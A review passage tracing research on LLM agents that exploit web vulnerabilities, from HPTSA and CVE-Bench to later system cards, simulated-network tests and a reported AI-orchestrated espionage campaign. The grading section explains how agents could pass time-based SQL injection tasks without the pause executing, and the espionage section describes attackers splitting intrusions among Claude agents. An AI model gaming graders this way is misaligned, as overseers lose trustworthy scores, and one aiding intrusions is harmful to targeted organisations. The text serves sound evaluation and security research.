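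Outsiders can rebuild part of the experiment because the CVE numbers are public and the description of the three levels is clear enough to copy. But they cannot check how the researchers adapted the prompts to each flaw or why the success rates fell.

The version of GPT-4 Turbo that HPTSA originally used is also no longer available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut it down on 26 March 2026, the third day of the conference where the revised paper appeared. OpenAI also scheduled the Assistants service, which the researchers had used to build the agents, for removal that August, and it plans to retire o3 on 11 December 2026. Even if the researchers released their code now, others would have to run it on a different model and could not tell whether a different score came from the model or from a problem with the original result.

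## 2025 to 2026: later benchmarks, laboratory tests and real attacks

Daniel Kang, who co-wrote the paper, went further than it did in a June 2024 interview for IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days*. He argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were wrong to rate their models no better than automatic scanners at finding vulnerabilities. He thought they had tested chatbots, which cannot access websites. He also said that nothing prevented attackers from using the method immediately, though defenders could use it for cheap security tests. He thought HPTSA might become a foundational technology because a team of agents with small tasks is cheaper and better than one agent with a very complicated task.

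Kang had little evidence on scanners, since his group had never run sqlmap by itself. His complaint about testing chatbots has held up better. By February 2026, OpenAI was testing its models as agents with a command line and hacking tools, and one of its three main cybersecurity tests came from Kang's group.

### CVE-Bench

The group published *CVE-Bench* in March 2025. It has 40 flaws in free, open-source web software, compared with 14 flaws in the revised HPTSA paper. All 40 have severity scores of at least 9.0 out of 10. The researchers selected them from CVE records published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. Setting up the software and reproducing an attack took 5 to 24 hours of work per flaw.

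An agent succeeds if it reaches any one of eight goals, such as reading files on the server, changing the database or logging in as the administrator. A program on the target system checks for success, whereas the researchers had read HPTSA's traces by hand. The agent also gets credit for exploiting a flaw that the researchers did not select. In one test, they told an agent about an SQL injection flaw in a payroll program, but the agent broke in through an easier flaw in the login form.

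The group compared three agents, all running on GPT-4o. T-Agent is the group's version of the HPTSA design, in which the SQL injection specialist uses sqlmap. Cy-Agent is a single agent built for capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into prepared systems to retrieve hidden text. AutoGPT is a general-purpose agent that criticises its own plans before acting. Each agent had five attempts per flaw and up to 30 steps per attempt.

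The best agents exploited about 10% of the 40 flaws (four) in the zero-day setting and 13% (five) in the one-day setting. T-Agent achieved the one-day result, while Cy-Agent exploited a single flaw. AutoGPT did as well as T-Agent in the zero-day setting. Sources differ on these figures. The zero-day rate comes from Kang's talk on the benchmark, and the one-day rate comes from the introduction to the paper's first version. The results section of that version instead gives 13% for zero-day and 25% for one-day, and the abstract of the peer-reviewed version gives only "up to 13%".

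T-Agent's 10% is far below the 42% that HPTSA scored in the revised paper. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the flaws differ, and the amount of help the agents received probably also affected the scores. Fang and colleagues adapted HPTSA's prompts to each target. In CVE-Bench, the agents received a standard list of goals, the application's address and, for software without a text-based interface, basic instructions for using it.

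In the first version of the paper, 68% of T-Agent's successes in the zero-day setting involved reading the database, which AutoGPT never managed. The paper attributes this to sqlmap, so part of T-Agent's advantage came from a tool that a single agent could also use. T-Agent cost $1.70 per task in this setting, compared with $0.80 for AutoGPT and $0.60 for Cy-Agent. Its agents sometimes coordinated poorly. In one successful attack, the supervisor told the specialist to write the attack by hand even though sqlmap had already confirmed an injection flaw. The specialist failed 12 times before the supervisor let it go back to sqlmap.

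### Faults in the grading

Automatic grading had its own problems. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a checklist for tests of AI agents. Kang and several of the CVE-Bench researchers took part and used their own benchmark as a case study.

The most serious fault concerned SQL injections that work by making the database pause. The grading program searched the database's log for the pause command, but the command can appear there without running, so an agent could pass by putting it in a part of the query that the database skipped. In another group of tasks, the agent had to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but the program also counted it as a success if the agent contacted the server directly. The researchers noticed this because a GPT-4o agent kept passing a task that should have been hard for it.

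Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe the corrections in *CVE-Bench v2.0*. Agents now have to extract specific data in the nine tasks with the pause fault. In the other three, the forbidden server now accepts requests only from the web application. Version 2.0 also fixes two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success, and one in which anyone could open the administrator's page without a password.

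Zhu and colleagues report that success rates fell by up to 32.5% after the pause correction and by up to 10% after the server correction. They describe the larger fall as absolute, but the nine affected tasks make up only 22.5% of the benchmark, so the overall score cannot have fallen by 32.5 percentage points. The figure may refer only to the affected tasks.

### From 10% to 90%

Less than a year after CVE-Bench appeared, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 90% of single attempts in the benchmark's zero-day setting, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The model had to probe the applications remotely, without their source code. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 87%.

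OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because of technical problems, and it used version 1.0 of the benchmark, which predates the corrections. These limitations cannot explain the whole rise. Even if GPT-5.3-Codex had failed all six missing tasks, and all its successes on the 15 tasks with known grading faults were false, it would still have succeeded in about 39% of attempts across the 40 tasks. That is nearly four times the best zero-day result of 2025, for which the agents had five attempts at each flaw.

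The model's possible exposure to the test material during training is harder to account for. The flaws became public in 2024, and Kang's group put the benchmark's code online in 2025, so either could be in the training data of a model released in 2026. Version 1.0 also contained fixed secrets for agents to steal, which Zhu and colleagues later replaced with random ones in case new models had learned them. The 2024 HPTSA experiment with GPT-4 avoided this problem.

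Another result in the system card suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex did not depend entirely on memory. OpenAI designed one exercise around a 2025 vulnerability and expected the model to look it up on the web. Without web access, the model found and exploited the flaw by probing the system.

OpenAI's security experts consider the CVE-Bench flaws "relatively straightforward", and OpenAI adds that web flaws matter less to serious attackers than flaws in operating systems. *ExploitBench* (2026) tests agents on the large programs that run code inside web browsers and similar software. It describes web flaws as qualitatively simpler, because an attack on one either works or doesn't, while an attack on a browser engine requires the agent to build up several capabilities in turn.

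For these reasons OpenAI did not rely on CVE-Bench alone. GPT-5.3-Codex also completed 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks, though it failed two that required it to evade defences or forge a trusted certificate. It solved none of the multi-stage attack challenges in a separate set from the security company Irregular. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, its first release at that level, while saying that it had no definitive proof the model belonged there. By then OpenAI's position was much closer to the view behind Kang's early criticism of the laboratories' ratings.

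### Did the team or the model make the difference?

The system card does not attribute the 90% to a team of agents. It credits the model's long runs partly to compaction, a technique that stops the context from growing too large. Fang and colleagues divided the work among agents for much the same reason.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated hacking systems, reports that developers have generally and gradually returned to single agents as models have improved and run short of context less often. In its own capture-the-flag experiments, single agents could outperform most of the multi-agent systems.

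*CyberEvolver* provides the best evidence for the HPTSA design itself. It tested T-Agent on a corrected version of CVE-Bench with four newer models, and also tested Cy-Agent and a deliberately minimal single agent. The table shows the share of flaws that each agent exploited within four attempts.

| Model | T-Agent, zero-day | Cy-Agent, zero-day | Minimal agent, zero-day | T-Agent, one-day | Cy-Agent, one-day | Minimal agent, one-day |
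|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.5% | 15.0% | 14.7% | 20.0% | 12.5% | 24.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.0% | 22.5% | 19.8% | 37.5% | 30.0% | 34.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.0% | 17.5% | 16.9% | 32.5% | 25.0% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.5% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 24.2% |

In the zero-day setting, T-Agent outperformed both single agents with every model. With Kimi-K2.5, it exploited 14 flaws to Cy-Agent's nine, but with DeepSeek-V3.1 and MiniMax-M2.5 the difference was one flaw. In the one-day setting, the minimal agent beat T-Agent with two of the four models. This fits the original reasoning behind HPTSA, that dividing up the search should help most when the agents haven't been told where to look.

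Giving the minimal agent more attempts did not close the zero-day gap. Using Kimi-K2.5, the minimal agent, Cy-Agent, exploited 20% of the flaws in 16 attempts, while the team, T-Agent, exploited 35% in four. However, the researchers limited Cy-Agent to 30 steps and left T-Agent on its default settings, so the team may have done more work in each attempt.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the team. T-Agent's zero-day score doubled from 17.5% with DeepSeek-V3.1 to 35% with Kimi-K2.5, although a newer model does not always help, as the o3 test with HPTSA had shown. The *CyberEvolver* system starts from the minimal agent and rewrites its instructions and tools after each failure. With up to 16 runs per target, it beat T-Agent's zero-day score on all four models, so a system can evidently recover from a bad approach without fixed specialist roles.

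Unequal budgets are a common weakness in this research. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) cites work by Tran and Kiela in which some apparent advantages of teams disappeared once single agents could use as many reasoning tokens as the teams. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a new hacking system should have to beat a good general coding agent that uses the same model and a comparable budget. Such an agent can write a script, run it and improve it based on the output, and the script can store intermediate results. This covers much of what a planner and manager do in a more elaborate system.

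By that standard, nobody has yet shown that HPTSA's structure is better than a plain agent. The hierarchy probably helped GPT-4, which had almost no successes without it in the group's own test. The case for teams as a foundational technology is weaker now that single agents can keep track of much longer tasks. Kang's expectation that teams would be cheaper has held up less well, since T-Agent was the most expensive of the three systems in CVE-Bench.

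### Unknown flaws and real intrusions

All of these benchmarks use flaws that people had already found. *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (Google, 2024) gave the first widely reported evidence that an LLM agent could find a previously unknown one. Google's agent, Big Sleep, found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it before the affected code reached an official release. The agent had SQLite's source code and started from recent changes to it, so its task was quite different from HPTSA's.

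Other tests measure whether models can attack targets much harder than web applications. In *ExploitGym*, agents try to turn vulnerabilities into working attacks, including on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 120. Agents still had non-trivial success rates with widely used defences switched on.

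By late 2026, models could also break into whole networks. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level above GPT-5.3-Codex. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on its hardest simulated company network. Both models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, which an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a route into it, so the models had to do original security research.

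The conditions still favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The institute nevertheless thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating. The result is also much stronger evidence than a high score on CVE-Bench, because compromising a network requires combining many steps, and no public record described how to break in.

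Evidence from real attacks is harder to assess because the details usually come from a company with an interest in how the attack is described. The clearest early case is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, Anthropic's model, to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

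The attackers' system resembled HPTSA in that it split the operation into smaller tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. It mostly used ordinary security tools. Claude made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that would let other security companies verify its account.

Anthropic detected this campaign in September 2025, 15 months after Kang's interview. Kang was right that attackers would adopt this kind of method, but there is no sign that they took it from the paper, and they used a much newer model than GPT-4. The paper's sandbox tests, in which GPT-4 exploited a few web flaws, did not show that criminals could already profit from using it this way in 2024.

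### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Kang had also told IT Brew that defenders could use the method, and agents have since become good at repairing software. *BountyBench* (2025) tests whether agents can detect, exploit and patch 40 flaws that companies had paid rewards for, across 25 systems. The best patching agent, OpenAI's Codex with the o4-mini model, had a median success rate of 90.6% within three tries. Detection was much harder. All eight agents detected flaws at a rate clearly above zero only when they were given the weakness type and the title of the original bug report.

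By October 2026, agents were also much better at finding flaws. *CWE-bench* (2026) tests whether they can find and repair flaws in real code without being told the type or location. The leading agents succeeded on 79% of the 250 tasks within four attempts, and *CWE-bench* concludes that automated repair is becoming practical. The best agent solved 198 tasks, but the top three had different strengths and together solved 226. A defender could gain from running several different agents, although this also means paying for more attempts.

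These scores can't be compared directly with those from the attack benchmarks, because the tasks differ. Defenders usually have the source code, which HPTSA and GPT-5.3-Codex did not have in their tests, and they can search a program for flaws before releasing it. But an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw. The three best agents in *CWE-bench* together left 24 tasks unsolved, and the benchmark covers 185 of the 956 active types of weakness in the standard catalogue.

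A patch also protects nobody until the people running the software install it. In the meantime, publishing it can help attackers. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, built exploits from Firefox's security patches. OpenAI tries to give defenders a head start by restricting some of its models' hacking abilities to users who verify their identity, and by offering a security agent free to selected open-source projects. It still expects powerful hacking abilities to spread quickly.

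Large software companies are probably in the best position to benefit, since they own their code and can distribute updates quickly. Small websites that run old open-source applications are in a worse position because they depend on others to find and patch flaws, and their owners may take months to install the patches.
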